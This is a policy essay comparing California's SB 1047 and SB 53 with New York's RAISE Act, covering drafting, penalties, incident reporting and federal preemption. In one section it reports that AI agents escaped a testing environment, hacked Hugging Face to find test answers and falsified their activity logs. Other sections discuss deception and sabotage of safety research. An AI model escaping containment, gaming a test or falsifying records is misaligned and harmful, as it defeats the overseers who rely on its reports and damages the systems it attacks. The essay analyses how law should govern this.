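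SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one way. If a company promises outside testing and then skips it, the Attorney General can seek a penalty for the broken promise alone, whereas SB 1047's main penalty required actual harm or an imminent risk.

The New York column below mostly follows a summary of the amended act by the law firm Davis Polk.

| | SB 1047 (final text, 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (as amended, 2026) |
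|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm; no release if such a risk remains | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Same as SB 53 |
| Catastrophic harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and autonomous models, $500 million of damage; comparable harms also count | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Essentially the same as SB 53 |
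| Fine-tuned and derivative models | Original developer answers for derivatives; a fine-tuner takes over after 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | Fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold; no rule for copies altered by others | Same count; incident reports may state what the developer does not know about copies altered by others |
| Size threshold | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
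| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 capped the first penalty at ten times SB 53's cap. A company just above SB 53's revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue for each violation.

SB 53's figure of 50 improves on "mass casualties", which SB 1047 never defined. But SB 53 also introduced vague terms. A weapon counts only if the model gave "expert-level assistance", and a cyberattack counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a person approves each stage of an attack without understanding it, a court would have to decide whether that oversight is meaningful.

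SB 53 comes closer than SB 1047's June 2024 text to settling whether a fine-tuner has to count the compute used to train the base model. A model's total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, but a "frontier developer" is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute themselves. A startup that makes a small change to someone else's model therefore does not become a frontier developer.

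It is less clear who must report an incident involving the startup's altered copy. A developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and "its" could include or exclude altered copies. In New York, Hochul's signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), recorded an agreement that a developer reporting on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its knowledge. The developer therefore doesn't have to account for work it never saw, but the agreement doesn't settle when it must file a report.

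SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were both reasonable and made in good faith. It can therefore penalize sincere but careless statements, which the 2024 perjury clause could not. Violating the SB 53 provision carries a civil fine but no jail time.

Under SB 53, smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers, a gap that may be deliberate.

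### What the legislature narrowed in 2025

Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53 in July 2025. In an analysis for a July 16 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "light-touch" and proposed to strengthen it, including with annual outside audits from 2030. Eight weeks later the Assembly privacy committee (2025) listed what legislators had since narrowed to meet opponents' concerns:

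- They dropped the audits.
- They raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They replaced the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They let companies send assessments of risks from internal use to the state in confidence, in summary form, instead of publishing them.

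The committee also noted that the bill had merged the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", which changed what the law covers. In the July version, a dangerous capability included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted text covers only cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group used a model to write its malware, ran the attack itself and caused $2 billion of damage, the July definition would have covered the attack, but the enacted one probably does not. SB 1047's final text would also have covered it if the target was critical infrastructure and the model had given precise instructions.

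One change went the other way, lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people in the July text to more than 50 in the enacted text.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The July amendments to SB 53 called only for developers to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, and the enacted text does not mention shutdown.

### New York's rewrite

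The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill used the same compute and cost thresholds as SB 1047. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

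According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the operative text with text modeled on California's. The New York State Senate also copied California's finding about "due care", which states a purpose but creates no duty.

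The rewrite only partly answers Hochul's objection. The new text is more specific about who is covered but less specific about how safe a model has to be, because each company decides what to promise in its framework. New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Developers have 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services and help pay for its work, and the department can write regulations, which could supply some of the missing detail.

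### Did clearer wording quiet the critics?

The public argument over SB 53 was milder than the one over SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that opponents now made their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in op-eds, and complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

The best-known claims of 2024 did not apply to SB 53, which has no perjury clause, no shutdown requirement and no safety standard that a critic could describe as a guarantee. Because the drafters had removed those duties, the disappearance of the claims from the debate is little evidence of the effect of clearer wording. The fairer test is whether opponents described the remaining provisions accurately, and their record is mixed.

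The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet acknowledged "meaningful improvements" in a letter quoted in the privacy committee's September analysis, and they raised several fair points. They asked the legislature to clarify who is responsible for models that others have substantially modified, a question the enacted text still does not resolve. They also cited the working group's warning about thresholds based on company size.

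But the letter was wrong to suggest that SB 53 completely exempted smaller companies' powerful models, since their developers still have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents. It objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error", but $1 million is the maximum, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. It also complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, without mentioning that the bill required only a "short and plain statement" that the company could amend later. These provisions were clear, and the coalition's lawyers could easily have checked them.

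The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warned that transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities. SB 53 lets companies redact both. The warning has some basis, because a company might misjudge what to redact, but the paper leaves out redaction, which is the main protection.

A16z largely moved away from arguments about wording. In September 2025, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argued on the firm's behalf that proposals in California and New York risked violating the Constitution by imposing costs on other states that far outweighed their local benefits. This argument concerns a state's power to regulate at all, so better drafting could not have answered it.

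Narrower duties probably explain most of the change in tone. Opponents still misdescribed clear provisions, but they had less at stake and less reason to alarm the public. In New York, the complaint about broad and unspecific obligations returned when legislators passed a bill with duties like SB 1047's, which supports this explanation. The comparison is imperfect because Li and Newsom had both helped shape the new approach, which made it harder to attack, and because nobody outside Wiener's office can check what lobbyists told him in private. The Senate's 37–0 vote for SB 53 is not useful evidence either, because Wiener had not yet added the transparency duties.

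### The criticism that transparency is too weak

Many of SB 1047's supporters thought the new law conceded too much. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had weakened it after technology industry lobbying. Transformer described enforcement without audits as more "trust" than "verify". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to discover violations.

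This criticism is strong because the company writes its own promises and holds most of the evidence about whether it has kept them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by contrast, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Public frameworks may also matter outside SB 53. Transformer suggested that courts could use them in negligence cases as evidence of what reasonable care requires, which would bring back part of SB 1047's standard after someone has been hurt.

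### OpenAI's "ambiguous" framework

The first prominent dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53. The group said that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

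OpenAI said it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and it had not found that ability when it tested the model. It also said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

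The accusation and OpenAI's reply are well documented, but a violation is not. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, so even its own reading of the framework left room for dispute.

In 2024, companies complained that legislators had written unclear rules, but in this case OpenAI had written the unclear rule itself. The company could have revised it before the release, and there are signs that it expected the problem. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

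SB 53 gives little guidance on how to read an unclear framework. The good-faith exception protects a company's statements about its compliance but doesn't cover the duty to comply. OpenAI could therefore have honestly and reasonably said that it followed its framework and still have broken the law by not following it. California courts sometimes read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. But a framework is not a contract, and courts can be reluctant to penalize someone under an unclear rule.

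The law also gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it. If a company changes a safeguard the day before it releases a model, outsiders may spend a month judging the release against the old framework. By comparison, the text of SB 1047 lagged behind its August amendments by only four days.

SB 53 may encourage vague frameworks, because a company that names its safeguards precisely is easier to catch breaking its word than one that promises "appropriate" measures. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California still faces. They favor the law's general approach, though they are not detached, since Cuéllar was one of the writers.

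### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

A more serious test of SB 53 came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents joined the attack and that agents falsified parts of their activity logs. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under the law.

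That is clearly right for three of the law's four kinds of incident, since two require death or bodily injury and another requires harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth is harder to rule out. It covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Falsifying logs looks like deception of this kind, and OpenAI had apparently designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception. The answer therefore depends on what "materially increased" means, and both the state's reading and the opposite one are defensible.

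The July 2025 text would probably have required a report. It did not include the condition about increased risk, and it covered a loss of control that damaged property without injuring anyone. The legislature narrowed both provisions that September.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He has a good case, because the bill's final text required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could have disputed whether the incident "demonstrably" increased that risk, but an incident could qualify even if no one was hurt. Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack is much more speculative.

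Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, the clearest public sign of enforcement so far. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing. The head of an AI control company suggested that the costs of complying could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. The year before, OpenAI had warned Newsom that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs.

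California has also taken up audits and shutdown again. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 creates a registry for people who audit AI. Neither law requires AI developers to be audited, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and broader incident reporting by November 16. SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, contained a version of each.

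### Federal attempts to override state laws

A proposed congressional moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025. That December, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which targeted "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws and raised the possibility of lawsuits against states. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* summarizes the argument for the order, which is that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for startups.

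For frontier models, that argument is weaker than it was in 2024. California and New York now use the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions, Illinois has passed a similar law, and the heaviest duties do not apply to startups. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation. Differences such as New York's 72-hour deadline are a nuisance for large companies, but a company can meet both states' deadlines by meeting the shorter one.

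Wiener has proposed SB 53 as a national model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had already argued against this, saying a weak national standard could be worse than a weak state one if it stopped other states from going further.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. The drafters prepared for both by making the law's provisions severable and stating that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. California can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, though Davis Polk noted, when summarizing New York's similar provision, that no such rule existed. Moses wrote on November 17, 2026 that a Justice Department task force was targeting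 California's AI laws, but still listed SB 53 as current law.

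## How should a technical AI law be drafted to survive public argument?

SB 53 avoided the best-known attacks of 2024 mostly because its drafters left out the duties that had drawn them. A legislature that wants to keep such duties can still word them to give fair critics less to object to and make false claims easier to refute.

### Rules for coverage, standards for conduct

Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles an hour a rule, because the legislature decides in advance what is allowed. They call "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard, because a court decides afterward whether a driver complied. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that rules are usually harder to write, since someone has to work out the right answer first. Standards are harder to use, since everyone who wants to obey one has to predict what a court will decide. Kaplow also argued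 that people are more likely to obey a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

Suppose a precise rule costs $2 million more to research than a standard, but saves each person who needs to understand the law $10,000 in legal advice. The rule pays for itself after 200 people. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number of companies under SB 53 at about five to eight, far too few to recover the expense. But many more people need to understand a publicly debated law than have to comply with it. Startups and academics across California wanted to know whether SB 1047 applied to them, and most needed only that answer. This is a good reason to use rules to define whom a law covers and standards to govern the few covered companies. SB 1047's final text roughly followed this pattern, with a coverage threshold in computing operations and dollars, and a duty of reasonable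 care.

People can misdescribe a number too. The same Brookings article placed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, which would mean a factor of roughly a thousand. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had put the gap at a factor of ten. If Brookings were right, it is hard to see how the law could already cover five companies. But readers can expose such an error quickly, while a dispute over what is "reasonable" may last until a court settles it.

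People can present a standard's worst case as its meaning without any apparent wish to mislead. New York's original RAISE Act would have banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a think tank's guide to the California and New York bills, labels this ban "Strict Liability", the legal term for responsibility without fault. The label has some basis, because the ban applied however careful the developer had been. But many readers would take the label to mean that a developer had to pay for any harm its model caused, and the word "unreasonable" made the ban much narrower than that.

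Later economists added another weakness of standards to Kaplow's account, which assumed that everyone knows what compliance costs. An AI developer knows much more than the state about what its safety tests cost and might find, and it can exploit this when arguing about what was reasonable.

However, rules can quickly become obsolete, as *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) warns in applying Kaplow's distinction to copyright law for language models. Compute thresholds are especially vulnerable because they count training operations, and models can also improve in other ways. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses this problem and points out that a law aimed at frontier AI still needs some trigger.

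The usual remedy is to let someone update the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York gives regulators this kind of authority, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature. New York's method is faster, but a similar power in SB 1047 let a16z warn that officials might extend the law to startups. The best compromise is probably an adjustable threshold with a fixed minimum, like the $10 million minimum added in August 2024, though an agency then cannot regulate a dangerous model that costs less than the minimum.

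### Definitions

A definition should state what a term means as well as what it does not mean. SB 1047's definition of reasonable assurance only ruled out certainty. The auditing standard's definition, "high, but not absolute," also states how much assurance the term requires.

A drafter who uses terms courts already know doesn't have to explain everything. "Reasonable care" was one such term. The June 5 shutdown clause used another, "custody, control, or possession", which resembles the phrase lawyers use for documents a party must hand over in a lawsuit. But a familiar term brings its case law with it, including parts the legislature might not want. Familiar terms may also help courts more than they help public debate. After the August change, NetChoice repeated the old complaint about guarantees against the new wording.

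A drafter can find circular definitions by trying to order them so that each uses only terms already defined. The June 5 text fails this test because "hazardous capability" and the limited duty exemption depend on each other. The California Legislature's enrolled text also fails, because its covered models included some made by "fine-tuning", which it defined as adjusting a covered model or a derivative. This loop is harmless because a model trained from scratch could qualify without any fine-tuning, which gives the definitions a starting point. "Descendant" works the same way if it means a child or a child of a descendant.

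The enrolled bill also repeated its cost condition for fine-tuning, a clause of more than 20 words, in four places. In two of them, both in the definition of a derivative, it produced the mistake that left out cheap fine-tunes. The drafters could have defined the idea once:

> "Major fine-tuning" means fine-tuning that uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. A copy of a covered model that has undergone major fine-tuning is a new covered model. Every other copy, altered or not, is a covered model derivative.

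This wording leaves no gap between the categories, but "every other copy" is so broad that even a trivial or badly damaged copy counts as a derivative.

### Limits and exclusions

A limit on a legal duty is safest in the sentence that imposes the duty, because people quote that sentence. Chamber of Progress still left out "provide reasonable assurance that" when it quoted the exemption, but anyone could show this by quoting the whole sentence. In the shutdown dispute, a16z could quote "a covered model" accurately without including the limit on downloaded copies, because that limit depended on a definition elsewhere in the bill.

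*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English in a collection of about 10 million words. Contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs and clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses. In two experiments with 184 participants in total, people remembered and understood passages with these features less well. MIT News reported that long definitions in the middle of sentences were a notable cause of difficulty, and that readers did significantly better when simpler sentences replaced them. A short limit such as "controlled by a developer" therefore belongs inside the sentence, while a long one should have its own. The experiments measured comprehension and did not test whether clearer laws attract fewer false claims.

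A law can also state whom it does not cover. The June 5 text did this with a list of exempt kinds of people and businesses, which the privacy committee thought invited evasion. An exclusion based on conduct is harder to abuse:

> A person does not become a developer by using, copying or altering a covered model, unless the alteration is major fine-tuning.

With this wording, nobody could plausibly have repeated a16z's claim that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. New York's law also exempts universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That exemption reassures academics, but it means the law would not cover a university that trained a dangerous model.

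Wiener and a16z each treated it as obvious whether SB 1047 reached companies outside California, but they gave opposite answers. One more sentence in the bill could have settled the question. The RAISE Act expressly applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

### Examples and safe harbors

Statutes rarely contain worked examples, but agency regulations contain many. In *Regulating by Example*, Morse and Osofsky (2018) argued that such examples make law and deserve the same weight as the surrounding text. A court following their approach would reason from an example to similar cases, much as it reasons from earlier decisions. Courts have differed on whether examples deserve that weight.

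SB 1047's June 20 exclusion for "publicly accessible" information needed an example to settle the case of scattered scientific papers. The drafters could have added:

> For example, if a model combines 20 published papers into instructions that a novice can follow, the instructions are not publicly accessible information merely because the papers are.

This would have closed the gap two months before the August amendments tried to close it. The drawback is that a badly chosen example becomes bad law, and opponents can attack it as a sign of what the state really fears.

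An official commentary beside the law is easier to write and revise than an explanation in the law itself, but weaker. The privacy committee's analysis plainly explained the limits of the shutdown requirement, but a16z could still argue from the words of the bill. The legislature should write the most important explanations into the law.

A safe harbor treats anyone who meets stated conditions as having complied with the law. The June 5 text contained a narrow one for good-faith errors about the exemption. A broader version would have treated a developer that followed a recognized testing standard as having taken reasonable care. *Interrogating LLM design* notes that courts can defer to outside technical guidelines in fields such as cybersecurity and environmental regulation, but that the bodies writing them may not be transparent or accountable.

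In 2024 there was no settled testing standard for frontier models that a safe harbor could refer to. Using the industry's own practices instead would have let companies decide how careful they had to be. SB 53 shows this danger, because its duty is very easy to understand but gives the public very little protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

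### Amendments and hostile readers

The privacy committee explained its June 20 amendments well, clause by clause, and printed the new text alongside the deleted words, which were struck through. But if someone copied a passage into an email without the formatting, the old and new words would run together. A dated table would be more useful to the public. It would list the old wording, the new wording, the reason for the change and the claims that were no longer true. Such a table might have stopped newspapers from printing the AI Alliance's description of the performance test more than two months after the test was removed. Calvin's summary of the August amendments was close to this, but he worked for one of the bill's sponsors, so opponents had a reason to distrust it. The table also carries a political risk, because it gives opponents a list of flaws that the bill's author has admitted.

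Before publishing a draft, its author should pay someone to make each clause sound as bad as possible and then look for ways to evade it. Opponents of SB 1047 did some of this work. In its August 2 letter, a16z pointed out that the shutdown definition lacked a control condition, and the legislature added one 17 days later.

Drafters can test a bill's definitions against known cases, as programmers test software. A simple set of cases would have caught SB 1047's mistake about cheap fine-tuning. An untouched download, a $500 fine-tune and a $50 million fine-tune should each fall into exactly one category, but under the enrolled text's list of fine-tuned copies, the $500 fine-tune fell into none. The bill required developers to write safety protocols specific enough for an outsider to readily check compliance, and its definitions would have benefited from the same specificity.

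Lack of time makes careful drafting difficult. Only nine days passed between the August 19 text of SB 1047 and the Assembly's final vote, and the bill was amended again in between. But mistakes can outlive a single bill, because a state that copies a statute also copies its ambiguities. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how New York brought its law into line with California's within six months of SB 53's signing.

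### The reasonable-assurance duty, rewritten

The June 20 text attached reasonable assurance to the safety protocol, which a developer had to write before training. The following version keeps the demand for high confidence but moves it to the time of release, when there is a finished model to test:

> (a) A developer shall not release a covered model, or continue to offer it, without reasonable assurance that neither the model nor its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. (b) "Reasonable assurance" means high confidence, but not certainty. It must rest on the tests in the developer's safety protocol and any other evidence that the developer has or could readily obtain. A competent evaluator with no stake in the release must be able to reach the same conclusion from that evidence. (c) A developer that had reasonable assurance does not violate this chapter merely because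 a critical harm later occurs, or because it did not foresee a particular misuse. (d) Example 1. Skilled testers remove a model's safeguards and find, in well-designed trials, that it gives novices no significant help with biological weapons. The developer's other tests are equally reassuring. After release, someone finds a harmful use that no competent tester had anticipated. The developer had reasonable assurance. (e) Example 2. The same trials are inconclusive, and the developer releases the model without further tests or added safeguards. The developer did not have reasonable assurance.

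Paragraph (c) directly contradicts the claims that developers had to guarantee safety or, in Li's words, "predict every possible use of their model". The old text contradicted the guarantee claim too, but supporters had to combine a duty with a separate definition to show it. Paragraph (b) addresses a16z's fair complaint about the purely negative definition.

The redraft would not have satisfied everyone. "High confidence" is still vague, and a critic could reasonably object that tests for some dangers are too immature to support it. Example 2 strengthens that objection because it would require a developer with inconclusive results to do more before release. But critics would at least have been arguing about a burden the legislature apparently wanted to impose.

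Paragraph (c) of the redraft weakens SB 1047's separate ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because it protects a developer whose good evidence turned out to be wrong. The state could still stop the developer from offering the model once new evidence appeared, but that would usually be too late for a model with open weights. The redraft also does nothing about dangers before release, such as the escape of OpenAI's models from a testing environment in 2026. Other duties, such as cybersecurity, would have to cover those.

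### The shutdown definition, rewritten

A quick repair of the June 20 shutdown definition would have been to state that a downloaded copy is a derivative and not a covered model. That would have settled the argument in Wiener's favor, but it would have damaged another clause. The same text made someone a developer for heavily fine-tuning "an existing covered model". If a downloaded copy were not a covered model, a company could have downloaded one, trained it heavily and denied that it was a developer. It is safer to leave the categories alone and define control:

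> (a) "Full shutdown" means stopping both the developer's training of a covered model and the operation of every copy of a covered model or derivative that the developer controls.
>
> (b) A developer controls a copy if the developer runs it, or if another company runs it under an agreement negotiated individually with the developer. A developer does not control a copy merely because it trained the model or can end a user's license.
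>
> (c) For example, if a company publishes a model's weights and a university downloads them, the company must be able to shut down the copies on its own servers, but it does not have to be able to stop or delete the university's copy.

The sentence about licenses guards against a hostile reading. A drafter might naturally define control as a legal right to have a copy stopped. Downloaded copies could then fall back under the shutdown requirement, because an open-weight license may let the developer terminate it and demand that the user delete the model.

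If this text had been in force, a16z could not have claimed that the requirement applied to models outside the developer's control, and an example in the law would have contradicted Li's fear that programs people had downloaded "will be deleted." Wiener's description of the law as "crystal clear" would have been much closer to the truth. The word "both" also rules out the argument that a developer could comply by being able to stop only its training run. But Y Combinator could still have warned of a "de facto ban" on open-source development, because the safeguards duty and the release ban did not depend on whether the developer controlled the model.

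The enrolled text achieved most of this by adding "controlled by a developer" in one more place. The longer version mainly helps with commercial partners, such as a cloud company that sells access to another company's model. It reduces flexibility, because developers would have to negotiate shutdown terms into their agreements with these partners. It also requires separate wording for the operators of computing clusters, because the June 20 text used "full shutdown" for their duty too, and they may not be developers.

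### Correcting false claims

Even when a law is well drafted, someone still has to cite the text when an opponent misstates it. The meta-analysis *Fact-Checking* combined 30 studies of political misinformation with 20,963 participants and found that corrections moved beliefs toward the truth by 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a correction ended up better informed than about 61 percent of those who did not. The effect was weaker when the correction refuted only part of a claim. This put SB 1047's supporters at a disadvantage, because many of the claims they disputed were partly true, and the bill did contain a perjury clause, for example.

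PsyPost (2018) reported on a broader meta-analysis of 65 studies and 23,604 people. It found that corrections had a moderate effect overall, but political misinformation was harder to correct than health misinformation, especially among well-educated partisans. Lobbyists and legislative staff are often well-educated partisans, though the results may not apply to people who work on bills for a living.

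An experiment from March 2011 suggested that corrections can also backfire. In *The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel showed 948 people an article about Sarah Palin's claim that President Obama's health plan would create "death panels". A control group saw the article alone, and the others saw it with a final paragraph explaining why the claim was false. The correction worked on Palin's less politically knowledgeable supporters, but her knowledgeable supporters became more likely to believe the claim. That second group was small, because only 19 percent of participants answered at least four of the five knowledge questions correctly, and few of those would have been Palin supporters. In its 2024 summary *Fact-checking works*, the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es cites later studies as having discredited the idea that corrections are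 generally counterproductive. The organization has an interest in that conclusion, but the meta-analyses also point to a positive average effect.

Even specialists can disagree widely about what a defined term led their colleagues to write, so a legislature should be very careful about giving ordinary words special meanings. In 2023, Chan and Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, not successful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this result combined how much a correction reduces a false belief with how much of the belief survives. In their 2025 reply, Chan and Albarracín defended the combined measure, which they called the "debunking effect", but reported that corrections alone had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Butler's team had counted 18 of 52 later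 papers as citing the 2023 work as evidence that corrections fail. Chan and Albarracín checked the same 52 papers and counted six.

### Where better drafting does not help

False claims about a bill can persist even when its text clearly contradicts them. In January 1994 the writer Betsy McCaughey claimed, citing page numbers, that President Clinton's health bill would prevent people from going outside its system to buy basic coverage they thought was better. The bill expressly stated that nothing in it prohibited individuals from buying any health care services, as Nyhan (2010) recounts in *Why the “Death Panel” Myth Wouldn’t Die*. Experts refuted her at once and the White House sent a rebuttal to newspapers across the country, but politicians and commentators kept repeating the claim, and her article won a National Magazine Award.

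Nyhan also pointed out that drafters cannot fix a claim with no basis in the bill. The death-panel claim was one, and so was the claim that SB 1047 would create an agency with "police powers" over AI research. The legislature could have added that the Frontier Model Division had no power to arrest anyone, but this might have made people wonder why the sentence was necessary. Nyhan cited research in which denials often reinforced the impression they were meant to remove, which is a reason to use disclaimers sparingly, including the ones in the redrafts above. He suggested instead damaging the reputations of people who repeatedly mislead, by publicly identifying them and pressing the media to stop giving them attention.

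Precise wording also makes evasion easier. A company can avoid a threshold of 10^26 operations by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25, with a model that is almost as capable. SB 1047's drafters included "other grave harms" of comparable severity because no list of catastrophes is complete, and deleting the phrase to satisfy critics would have left a gap. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends aiming for "a modicum of order" in AI development rather than absolute control. A drafter who follows that advice would accept some evasion at the edges of a clear rule if the alternative is a vague one that frightens people it was never meant to cover.

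Legislators sometimes leave a clause unclear because they cannot agree on a clear one. Each side can vote for the same words and hope that a court will later prefer its reading. No direct evidence shows that this happened with any particular clause in SB 1047, but the bill did advance with important questions unsettled. When the privacy committee recommended its June amendments, it listed six matters on which Wiener had promised further work, including enforcement and the exclusion for public information, and wrote that "the devil will be in the details". If the committee had insisted on settling all six first, the bill might have missed the end of the session in August. Advancing the bill gave opponents two more months to campaign against wording that its own supporters regarded as unfinished.
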